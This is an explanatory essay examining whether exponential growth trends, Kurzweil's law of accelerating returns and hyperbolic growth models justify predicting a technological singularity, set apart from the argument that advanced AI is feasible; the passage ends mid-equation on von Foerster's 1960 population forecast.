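# Do exponential trends justify predicting a technological singularity? The trend argument and the argument from AI feasibility

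## What a technological singularity is, and two arguments for expecting one

A technological singularity is a predicted period in which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that people living through it can no longer use earlier experience as a guide. The idea dates from the 1950s, when it concerned technology in general, but most discussion of it is now about artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters give two different arguments for expecting a singularity. Some argue from trends. Computing has improved by a roughly constant percentage each year for decades, and they argue that this kind of growth will end in upheaval if it continues. Others argue that people can and will build machines that do nearly all the intellectual work humans do, and that the world will be very different afterwards. Readers often treat these as a single argument, so a critic who finds fault with the trend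 argument may assume that the argument from AI needs no answer.

People have used the word "singularity" for several claims, and much depends on which one is meant. The most modest is that AI will matter. A stronger claim is that it will transform society, and a still stronger one is that it will set off a runaway process of self-improvement. Any of these claims may come with a date, which needs its own evidence.

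### What writers have meant by the word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no finite value. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x falls toward zero, and has no value at zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to human history. In *John von Neumann*, a memorial article for his friend and colleague, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. His account of the conversation is one sentence long and gives neither a mechanism nor a date. Von Neumann's own 1955 essay in Fortune, *Can We Survive Technology*, attributed a crisis to the Earth's limited size. It argued that the industrial revolution had stayed safe by spreading over more territory, and was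 running out of room.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for a singularity. He opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers traces the modern argument to this passage and notes in *The Singularity* (2010) that people now often use "singularity" as another name for the explosion.

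For the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the essential feature of a singularity was the arrival of minds greater than human ones, however they arose. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed four possible routes: intelligent computers, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He compared the change to the rise of humanity. Animals adapt at about the speed of natural selection, whereas humans can try out possibilities in their heads, thousands of times faster, and a greater intelligence would widen the gap again. Vinge thought we would then have to discard our existing models of the world. He took von Neumann's remark to be about "normal progress", which he thought would produce only a glut of technical riches without superhuman intellect.

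The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized a broader form of the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expects humans to merge with their machines, and in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) he still gives a date of about 2045. He concedes in both books that growth rates will stay finite, and in the later one he calls the word a metaphor for a shift that people cannot yet comprehend. Taken literally, the 2005 definition is easier to meet than Vinge's. The Industrial Revolution would arguably meet it, since it was fast by the standards of its time and nobody has reversed it.

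Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, complained in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that people were mixing up different ideas about the singularity. He sorted these ideas into three schools, each with a core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies, AI included, with fair precision | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
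| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind | Only an equally intelligent mind could foresee what a superhuman one will do, so that future is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology; technology that raises intelligence closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and the ascent is very rapid | Good, Yudkowsky |

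Yudkowsky thinks the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might try to describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. On the strong event-horizon view, nobody can make forecasts about that period. On the strong explosion view, forecasting is possible but this forecast is wrong, because progress stops following the old curve once the designers think at the speed of transistors. Evidence that a curve is smooth therefore doesn't support an explosion, and may count against one.

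An intelligence explosion also doesn't have to be a singularity in the mathematical sense. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) a class of growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't approach infinity at a fixed date.

### Doubling, levelling off and extending a curve

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows by 10 per cent a year reaches 110 after one year, 121 after two and about 133 after three, so the yearly gain increases. The doubling time is also constant. For a yearly growth rate r, it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + r). At 10 per cent, the quantity reaches 200 after 7.3 years, 400 after 14.5 and 800 after 21.8.

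Kurzweil illustrates how exponential growth misleads people with a lake on which the lily pads double every few days. The owner sees pads on less than 1 per cent of the water, thinks the lake is safe and goes on holiday. While he is away, the pads double seven times, a 128-fold increase, and he returns to a covered lake and dead fish. The example is a good warning against early complacency, but it also shows growth that stops, since a covered lake has no room for an eighth doubling.

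Growth that looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling follows an S-curve. The standard example is the logistic curve. Suppose that the pads start on 1 per cent of the lake and follow a logistic curve that begins by almost doubling in each period. After three periods they cover 7.5 per cent of the lake, compared with 8 per cent under plain doubling. Someone with rough measurements from those three periods could hardly tell the two curves apart. After seven periods the logistic curve gives 56 per cent, while plain doubling gives an impossible 128 per cent.

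Extrapolation means assuming that a pattern in past data continues beyond the data. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates that if the world economy keeps growing at the pace of the past fifty years, it will be about 4.8 times as large in 2050 as it was when he wrote, and about 34 times as large in 2100. These figures imply growth of roughly 4 per cent a year between 2050 and 2100. If growth slipped to 3 per cent after 2050, the multiple for 2100 would be 21. The arithmetic is sound in either case, so the only doubt is whether growth will continue at the assumed rate.

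### The trend argument

With these terms in hand, the argument from curves takes three premises:

1. Key measures of technology, above all the price and performance of computing, have grown exponentially.
2. This growth will continue.
3. Continued growth of this kind brings a technological singularity.

These premises imply that a technological singularity is coming. The first is a matter of record, though people may dispute which measures count as key. The second, that the trends will continue, is an extrapolation, with the weakness shown by the lake example. Critics mostly attack these two. The third premise deserves more attention than it gets, because extending a curve of computations per dollar predicts only more computations per dollar. The argument still has to show how that increase would lead to a break in human history.

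Kurzweil does connect the trends to a singularity. He starts from his law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological evolution speeds itself up. From the resulting curves, he predicted that supercomputers would be powerful enough to emulate human intelligence by about 2010, and personal computers by about 2020. He also took brain scanning to be improving exponentially, and expected it to yield software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. Computers would then pass for human in conversation by the end of that decade, combine human skills with the speed and memory of machines, and go on to improve themselves. This argument depends mostly on claims about what engineers can build and what would happen once they had built it, while the curves mainly provide the timetable. The best-known version of the trend argument therefore includes a version of the argument from AI feasibility.

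More recent versions of the trend argument use measures of AI itself instead of the price of computing. *Addressing Objections to the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts about 60 per cent odds on explosive growth driven by AI, with world output rising by well over 10 per cent a year. Its main reason is that such growth follows if the trends behind AI improvement continue at anything like their current rates. Measures of AI capability bear more directly on what AI will do than measures of transistors, but the argument still assumes that the trends will continue, and that assumption is as open to doubt as before.

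### The feasibility argument

The other argument does without growth curves in its premises:

1. People can build advanced AI, meaning AI that does nearly all the intellectual work humans do, at least as well as they do it, and they will build it.
2. The arrival of advanced AI would bring large change, meaning change at least as great as that of the Industrial Revolution.

The argument concludes that large change is coming. Its first premise, that people can and will build advanced AI, combines a claim about minds and machines with a claim about people's motives, and the two need different support. Vinge took seriously the possibility that advanced AI can't be built. He mentioned the philosophical objections of Roger Penrose and John Searle, and a conjecture that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed. If that conjecture were right, the computers of 1992 would have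 been as much as ten orders of magnitude (a factor of ten billion) less powerful than a brain. He had few doubts that people would build advanced AI if they could, because automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a law against it would only ensure that somebody else built it first.

Nothing in these premises implies an explosion. AI systems could equal the best human experts, never get any better, and still change the world as much as steam power did. For a singularity in Good's sense the argument needs a further premise:

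3. Advanced AI systems would design better AI systems, which would design better ones still, and the gains would not shrink so quickly from one round to the next that the process peters out.

Chalmers separates the steps: there will be human-level AI, it will lead to AI above that level, and that will lead to AI as far above humans as humans are above ants. Good thought all of this would "unquestionably" follow, but a better designer does not guarantee runaway growth. A post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, notes that exponential improvement in the inputs to chess programs has produced only linear improvement in their playing strength. If designing AI is like chess in this respect, machine intelligence would grow at little more than a linear rate. This is still disputed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds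 evidence that feedback could outpace diminishing returns. Accepting both premises of the feasibility argument does not require settling this dispute.

### Rejecting one argument and keeping the other

If the price of computing stopped falling tomorrow, the premise that growth will continue would be false, and the trend argument, in its usual form, would fail. We still would not know whether people could build advanced AI with existing machines or better software, or what such AI would do to the world. There could therefore be other reasons to expect a singularity.

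Several writers who expect great things of AI do not rest their case on exponential trends. Bostrom places little weight on the historical pattern of ever faster growth. He avoids the word "singularity" because of its confused uses, and he holds that the case for taking a machine intelligence revolution seriously "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises". In *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon declined to assume that technological trends are exponential. This does not make either case sound, but it does mean that an objection to exponential extrapolation does not apply to them.

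Because of this confusion, one participant in an online discussion of Kurzweil's book immediately dismissed the whole family of singularity ideas on first meeting them in an encyclopedia article full of Kurzweil quotations and exponential graphs. The participant still believed that AI was achievable and would affect the world profoundly. These views were consistent, since the participant had rejected the trend argument but still accepted both premises of the feasibility argument. But the dismissed ideas included Good's intelligence explosion, which the graphs gave no grounds for rejecting.

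The two arguments are logically separate, but their evidence overlaps. Vinge thought it probably foolish to expect human-equivalent AI before there was hardware as powerful as a brain, so a long record of improving hardware gave him some reason to believe that such AI was possible. He also relied largely on that record when he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a window that has about four years left. Good had thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would appear within the twentieth century, but none did. The feasibility argument doesn't include a date, so predicting one requires further evidence, which may have to come from the exponential trends.

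## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and its critics

People extended curves of technological growth toward a limit long before computers existed. The American historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904. As Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable*, he started from the rate at which coal extraction doubled, took it as a guide to technology in general, and later applied the law to human thought. By 1909 he was predicting that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, which did not happen.

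Coal was a poor basis for such a forecast because no country can keep doubling its coal output forever. Ray Kurzweil's version of the trend argument is stronger than Adams's because it assumes that every particular technology will reach a limit.

### Why growth is supposed to outlast each technology

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil says that each technological "paradigm", meaning a method such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, follows an S-curve. When a method nears its limit, engineers turn to another and growth resumes. Fisher and Severini describe the result as a cascade of S-curves, each steeper than the one before, which together make a continuing exponential. Kurzweil counts five methods in computing so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth. He expected it to end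 by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

His main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy. Exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but these points curve upward. Kurzweil puts the doubling time at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by 2001.

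He explains the growth by feedback, since better computers help people design still better ones. His simplest model has two assumptions. The computing power that a dollar buys, V, is proportional to W, the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Knowledge in turn accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW, so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the growth rate rises, which is how Kurzweil explains the upward bend in his chart. The model assumes that a given amount of computation always yields the same amount of new knowledge, however much people already know. Several of his critics disagree, saying that discoveries get harder to make as knowledge grows.

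Kurzweil also applies the law to technology as a whole, and to biological evolution before it. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. That figure is right if each decade is counted at the rate it reaches by its end, but a smoothly rising rate gives closer to 15,000. A larger problem is that progress has no unit of measurement. Anyone can check a claim about calculations per second, but it is unclear what would confirm or refute a claim about "years of progress".

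### From computing power to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil turns the chart into a forecast about intelligence by estimating the brain's computing capacity. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In the 2001 essay, he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023. He called such hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence and expected the software to come mainly from brain scanning. His forecast that computers will pass for human by 2029 depends on both the hardware and the software.

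The date of 2045 comes from a further calculation, which the research group AI Impacts reconstructs in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. In this calculation, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. The world will by then spend about $10¹² a year on computing, which will add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second each year, Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and the same yearly spending will add 10³⁵, a billion times the human total. On the website for *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil cites this factor of a billion when he sets the date at 2045.

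This calculation requires the price of computing to fall much faster than it was falling when he wrote. A billionfold improvement is about 30 doublings. For these to happen between the early 2030s and 2045, computing per dollar would have to double about every five months. At one doubling a year, the improvement would take 30 years and the date would move to the 2060s.

The choice of a billion also needs a defence, because by the same figures machines match the whole human race in raw computing more than a decade earlier. In remarks quoted in *Ray Kurzweil's predictions*, Kurzweil said that in 2045 people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. The publisher's summary of his 2024 book gives the same date but only a millionfold increase. It is hard to see how the date follows from the multiple if the multiple can shrink by a factor of a thousand without changing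 the date.

| Step in the forecast | What the computing charts supply | What Kurzweil has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Machines equal the brain's raw power | The price of a calculation | An estimate for the brain, and the assumption that calculations per second are the right measure |
| Machines pass for human by 2029 | Affordable hardware | Software, which he expects mainly from scanning and modelling the brain |
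| Machines redesign themselves ever faster | More hardware for each redesign | A reason to think that improvements will not become too hard to find |
| Human life changes irreversibly around 2045 | A date for a given amount of computation | A reason to think that this amount marks a break in history |

### Which technologies count

The trends in Kurzweil's charts are themselves open to the objection that he chose favourable technologies. Aviation would have given a different picture. A speed record for crewed aircraft set in 1976 was still standing decades later, and airlines retired the supersonic Concorde without a faster successor. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) that technology had changed his own life less than his grandmother's. Between her birth in the 1880s and her death in the 1960s, she saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes,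 antibiotics and nuclear power, while child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 per cent. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen the spread of computing.

Kurzweil replies that the law applies to all technology but shows up most precisely in what he calls information-based technologies, such as computer memory, communications and DNA sequencing. Some of his examples are impressive. He writes in *The Singularity Is Near* that biochemists in 1990 had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome. Sceptics among them, he says, thought the whole genome would take a century, but the project took less than 15 years.

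Restricting the law to information technology answers the aircraft counterexample, but it weakens the case for a singularity. Kurzweil says the singularity will come from many interacting technological revolutions, not from computation alone. His prediction therefore requires progress in medicine and manufacturing to speed up too, and a chart of computer prices is only indirect evidence that it will.

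Nordmann picks his inventions as freely as Kurzweil does, which weakens his evidence. One reader replied under Nordmann's article with a long list of changes since about 1957, including magnetic resonance imaging, container shipping and satellite navigation. Kurzweil's charts show how well machines perform, while Nordmann asks how much difference they make to people's lives. Kurzweil defines a singularity as a change in people's lives, so Nordmann's measure is more relevant, though much harder to quantify.

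### Milestones chosen with hindsight

Another set of Kurzweil's charts plots major events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web and shows the gaps between them shrinking. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curve he wanted. Lanier argued that someone could as easily plot Sputnik, the Apollo landings, the space shuttle and a run of failed Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration was winding down. He also listed the American Revolution, the Civil War, women's suffrage, civil rights and the movements of the 1960s, which on a graph would have pointed to a moral singularity in about 1969.

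In reply, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists of key events from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists differ in detail but show the same acceleration. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had compiled two of the lists, grouped the events into 28 "canonical milestones", and the acceleration remained.

This rules out Kurzweil's personal taste as the source of the line, but the compilers may share a bias, since all of them were looking back from roughly the same moment and knew far more about recent events than remote ones. The charts plot the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, both on logarithmic scales. Suppose a historian lists one event from 10 years ago, one from 100, one from 1,000 and so on, back to a million. The gaps between them are 90 years, 900 years, 9,000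 years and so on, and the points lie on a perfectly straight line. A historian who did the same in 1900 would have got the same line, with the events crowding toward 1900. Change may really have sped up, but this kind of chart would look much the same if it hadn't and the compilers just remembered the recent past better.

### Whether the whole sequence levels off

Modis concluded from the same milestones that the entire sequence is itself an S-curve, so the pace of change will slow rather than rise forever. On this view, Kurzweil's cascade is the steep part of one larger curve. As with the lily pads on the lake, we can't tell from early data who is right.

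Kurzweil accepts that technological growth has a ceiling. In the 2001 essay, he writes that rabbits in a new habitat multiply until they run out of food, but that technological evolution draws on resources that are "relatively unbounded", namely the tools it has already produced and the variety of its surroundings. He doesn't expect the limits of matter and energy to constrain it for a couple of centuries. In the *Epilogue* to the 2005 book, he puts the capacity of the universe at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second.

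Kurzweil and Modis both expect the curve to flatten eventually, but they disagree about how high it will go first. Kurzweil's figure is a limit on what matter could compute. People might stop much earlier because they can't afford the next generation of machines or can't work out how to build it. Modis needs evidence that the ceiling is close, and fitting a curve to data from before growth slows gives very little information about where the curve will flatten.

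### The charge of simple-minded extrapolation

Nordmann also argued that even if technology really had accelerated, the line leading to the singularity would be a "simple-minded extrapolation of an existing pattern". Moore's law held partly because the semiconductor industry adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums to stay on it. There is no reason to expect the same curve in fields without such a plan. His example was the brain-computer interface. Users could send 2 bits per minute to a computer in 2002 and 40 in 2006. Enthusiasts inferred that the method would be as fast as speech by 2020, ignoring how hard users had to concentrate to send each bit.

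The charge is not quite fair to Kurzweil, who predicted the end of Moore's law and has a theory of why growth should continue after it. But the theory requires a new method to be ready each time an old one reaches its limits. Computing has changed methods successfully four times, which is encouraging but a small sample. In 2001 Kurzweil thought it "obvious" that three-dimensional circuits would come next, and he favoured building them with carbon nanotubes. Predicting that some successor will arrive is easier to justify than predicting which one or when.

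The reader who listed the changes since 1957 also thought that Nordmann had missed the point. This reader considered past acceleration only supporting evidence and thought the real question was whether people can get enough processing power to create a self-improving AI. That defence makes the feasibility argument, rather than the trend argument, the main case for a singularity.

### The growing complexity of the brain and of software

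Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves criticized the software step in 2011. They argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, according to AI Impacts' summary in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*. Programmers could get that software by understanding the brain in scientific detail, finding a way to duplicate brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought a detailed understanding unlikely by 2045 because of what they called the "complexity brake". In a passage that The Dish quotes in *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they say that understanding the brain's structure gets harder as people learn more, because closer study keeps revealing more variation. This contradicts the assumption in Kurzweil's model that knowledge never becomes harder to gain. They mainly disputed the date, and allowed that a singularity "might one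 day occur" (quoted in *Existential risk from AI*).

In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that the critics he was answering had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments of his 2005 book. In the book, he argues that most of the detail in a brain is random and that the design of a brain region is simpler than that of a single neuron. He also points out that the genetic difference between chimpanzees and humans is only a few hundred thousand bytes. If he is right, the specification for human intelligence may be short, but a short specification can still be very hard to work out, just as a brief message in an unknown script can be very hard to decipher.

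In 2005 Kurzweil expected scientists to understand in detail how every region of the brain works within two decades. In 2026 they still don't, so Allen and Greaves have the better record on this point. But engineers built today's leading AI systems by training large neural networks, mostly on text, rather than by scanning brains. This approach is closest to creating an equivalent from scratch. Slow progress in neuroscience therefore held AI back less than either side's emphasis on the brain would suggest. Kurzweil deserves some credit for mentioning in 2001 that people might train massively parallel networks to understand language and then have them read the world's literature, although he considered copying the brain "the most compelling scenario".

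### Exponential effort and linear progress

François Chollet, an AI researcher, extended the complaint from the brain to science in general. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he observed that the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years between 1500 and 1900, and then grew about tenfold every 50 years. Yet physics did not advance many times further between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before, and may have advanced slightly less. Chollet concluded that discoveries become exponentially harder within a field, and that exponential growth in resources only just offsets this, so progress is roughly linear.

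He illustrated the idea with a simulation. A field contains 100 possible discoveries, each of which has a random impact and takes a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another. Each has the same amount of effort available and picks the discoveries that give the most impact for that effort. On average over 100 runs, the first researcher achieved 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

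The simulation illustrates the mechanism but does little to show that it operates in reality. Chollet gave the field a finite stock of discoveries, and he concedes that an infinite stock would make progress proportional to effort. Exponential decline would also require the three figures to fall at a constant rate, but the second is 61 per cent below the first and the third only 21 per cent below the second. Chollet says he had no data, though in a later note he cites a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen as a source of some.

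Kurzweil generally answers such arguments by saying that new paradigms open up new discoveries. In his contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he also claims that innovation is "multiplicative, not additive", because innovators aim to improve things by multiples. Chollet anticipated the point about paradigms and argued that new ones also become harder to find.

Kurzweil and Chollet may each be right about the quantity he has in mind. Chollet himself says that computers had become about a million times faster since 1960, while knowledge of computer science had become only a few times broader. Kurzweil's law describes the growth in computer speed well, but the trend argument works only if the law also describes the growth in knowledge. If exponentially growing effort sustains these trends, growth will slow when people can no longer keep multiplying the money and the researchers.

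### What his record of predictions shows

Kurzweil cites his own forecasting record in support of the law. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, he writes that his models had proved predictive during the 1990s, and forecasts that by 2009 computers will "disappear" and that glasses and contact lenses will write images directly onto the retina. His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, contained 108 predictions for 2009 by his count. He judged 89 of them entirely correct, 13 "essentially correct" because they would come true within a few years, three partly correct, two about ten years off and one wrong. His success rate was therefore 94 per cent including the "essentially correct" predictions and 82 per cent without them. According to *Ray Kurzweil's predictions*, he claims 86 per cent on a larger set of 147 predictions.

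Such scores depend heavily on how the grader reads the wording. In *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), the science journalist John Rennie examined a number of the predictions. Kurzweil had said that three-dimensional chips would be common by 2009, and he counted this as correct. Rennie cited a 2008 market survey that expected such chips to reach only about 25 per cent of the memory market, and 6 per cent of the rest, by 2015. When a blogger doubted the prediction about displays in eyeglasses, Kurzweil answered that some existed and that he had never said they would be common. A longer-range prediction, that the American economy and stock market would grow continuously through 2019, had failed by the 2008 financial crisis.

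Rennie did not grade all 108 predictions, so his examples can't be used to calculate a competing accuracy rate. Kurzweil's objection to the blogger's list of seven apparent failures was also fair, since critics can select misses as easily as a forecaster can select hits. In a sound assessment, the meaning of every prediction would be fixed in advance, and someone other than the forecaster would do the grading. The grader should also take into account how surprising each prediction was. Kurzweil's admirers praise him for predicting in 1990 that people would use networked computers in daily life, but Rennie notes that the French already had almost three million terminals for that purpose in 1987.

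Even a rigorous score would mostly be evidence about Kurzweil's ability as a forecaster. His law predicts how much computing a dollar will buy, not whether people will want computers in their earrings or whether schools will teach through software. Someone with good judgement and contacts in the right laboratories could do well on such questions without any law, and a poor judge of consumers could do badly even if the law were true. The law implies that the doubling time for computing per dollar should keep getting shorter, so a steady doubling time would count against it, even though computers would still be improving exponentially.

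### The 2029 date in late 2026

Kurzweil's best-known prediction is due in about three years, and its chances depend on the version. He has bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine will pass for human by 2029. When Rennie described the bet in 2010, researchers were objecting that nobody had more than the faintest idea how to build such a machine. AI systems now converse fluently on almost any subject and write working software, so a pass by 2029 looks much more plausible than it did then. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) also quotes Kurzweil as saying that AI will by then "do everything that any human being can do". That standard is much harder to meet, since people also nurse patients, repair roofs and look after small children.

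If a machine passes for human by 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the importance of cheap computing and about a date that many experts got wrong. He will have been wrong about the method, because he expected the software to come mainly from models of the brain. His prediction of a singularity in 2045 would still need separate support, because a machine that passes for human would not show that computing per dollar will double every five months, or that a billionfold increase would bring a singularity.

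## Which growth curves contain a singularity, and what history shows

Kurzweil's date of 2045 is when a rising curve reaches an amount of computing he considers large enough for a singularity. The curve just keeps rising after that date. Some other curves rise to infinity at a finite date and have no meaningful value after it, so they contain a singularity in the mathematical sense. Since 1960 researchers have fitted such curves to the history of world population and output, and the fitted curves reach infinity at dates between 2004 and the 2040s. If history followed such a curve, the trend argument would be much stronger, because the trend itself would contain the break.

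### Why exponential growth never reaches infinity

An exponential curve has a finite value at every date. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows by 10 per cent a year reaches about 2.5 × 10⁴³ after a thousand years. Nothing physical could grow that much, but the figure is still finite. The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) lists this among his "mathematical quibbles" about the technological singularity in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. He contrasts 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity at t = 1, with 2ᵗ, which never does, and observes that many advocates of a singularity argue only for exponential growth.

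People also talk about the "knee" of an exponential curve, the bend where growth seems to take off. The position of the bend depends on the choice of axes. On a graph of 50 years of 10 per cent annual growth, the curve stays near the bottom for decades and then turns sharply upward, ending 117 times higher than it began. On a graph of 100 years, those first 50 years take up less than 1 per cent of the height and look flat, and the sharp turn comes near the end of the century. On a logarithmic scale, the curve is a straight line with no bend. Someone who says that we have reached the knee is therefore describing the graph, and people in 1950 or 2100 could say the same with as much justification. Anyone who expects a break in history at a particular point on an exponential curve needs a reason other than the curve's shape.

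### The equation behind the curves

Economists often describe growth that depends on size with one equation:

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A is the size of the quantity, dA/dt is the rate at which it grows, k is a positive constant, and r measures how strongly growth responds to size. If r is 0, the quantity gains the same amount every year. If r is between 0 and 1, the yearly gain rises less than proportionally with size, so growth is slower than exponential.

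At r = 1 the gain is proportional to size. Dividing both sides by A gives dA/A = k dt, and integrating from a starting value A₀ gives

A = A₀eᵏᵗ

which is exponential growth. At r = 2 the same steps give 1/A₀ − 1/A = kt, and so

A = A₀/(1 − kA₀t)

The denominator shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(kA₀), where A becomes infinite. This is hyperbolic growth. For any r above 1, the date of the infinity is

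t* = 1/((r − 1)kA₀ʳ⁻¹)

The term kA₀ʳ⁻¹ is the growth rate at the start. If we call this rate g, then t* = 1/((r − 1)g), so the date depends only on the current growth rate g and on r, which measures how strongly growth responds to size.

Suppose that A starts at 1 and initially grows by 1 per cent a year. With r = 2, A becomes infinite after 100 years. With r = 1.5 this takes 200 years, with r = 1.1 it takes 1,000, and with r = 1 it never happens. A small error in r can therefore move the date by centuries.

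| Years | Exponential (r = 1) | Double exponential | Hyperbolic (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 90 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 99 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 100 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 5.6 | infinite |
| 200 | 7.4 | 595 | no meaningful value |

The hyperbolic curve reaches infinity in a finite time because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 50 years, the next 25, then 12.5, and so on, and these times add up to 100 years. The exponential curve takes 69 years for every doubling, so it never reaches infinity.

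### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In double exponential growth, A grows at a rate proportional to A log A. The table uses a relative growth rate of 0.01 × (1 + ln A), so that this curve also starts at 1 per cent a year. Its doubling times shrink too, from 53 years to 34, 26 and then 20, but they shrink so slowly that their sum has no limit, so the curve is finite at every date. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord gives the general test in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If dA/dt = f(A), the time needed to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from A₀ upward, and the curve has a singularity only if that integral is finite.

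Rising growth rates therefore do not by themselves show that a singularity is coming. A measure that grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after, and so on would grow faster than any exponential but never become infinite. Kurzweil preferred the double exponential and took the upward bend in his computing charts as evidence for it. He found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

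The choice of equation can matter more than the data. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, the economist Ihor Kendiukhov (2020) assumes that AI starts at a hundredth of human intelligence and doubles every 18 months while humans design it, so it reaches the human level in ten years. AI then takes over the designing, r changes from 1 to 2, and intelligence becomes infinite 2.2 years later. If growth instead depends on the logarithm of the designer's intelligence, intelligence never becomes infinite. Kendiukhov offers the numbers only as an illustration. Because growth before the switch is the same in both cases, no one could use data from that period to determine which equation would hold afterwards.

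### What counts as exponential depends on the scale

Walsh's other quibble is about measurement. If a measure of intelligence grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, and nobody knows which of the two is the right measure of intelligence. For example, the complaint that chess programs have improved only linearly is based on Elo points, the standard rating for players, which use a logarithmic scale. Ord notes that the same improvement is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A claim that intelligence will grow exponentially therefore means little without a specified scale.

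Some changes of scale can remove an infinity from a growth curve, but taking logarithms can't, since the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. For example, a machine's average time between failures becomes infinite when its reliability reaches just 100 per cent. Perfect reliability at a narrow task would be useful without being a break in history, so an infinity in a chart of machine ability might mean very little.

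Population avoids this problem because it is counted in people, a unit nobody disputes. It has also provided the clearest test of hyperbolic growth.

### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, predicted that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, about five weeks from now. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) describes the 1960 article as among the first to identify growth of this kind, which reaches infinity at a finite date, in population data.

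Von Foerster's group reasoned that crowding slows growth in most species because animals compete for food and space. Humans communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope with nature better than a smaller one. The group therefore let the growth rate rise with population and fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The result was

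N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

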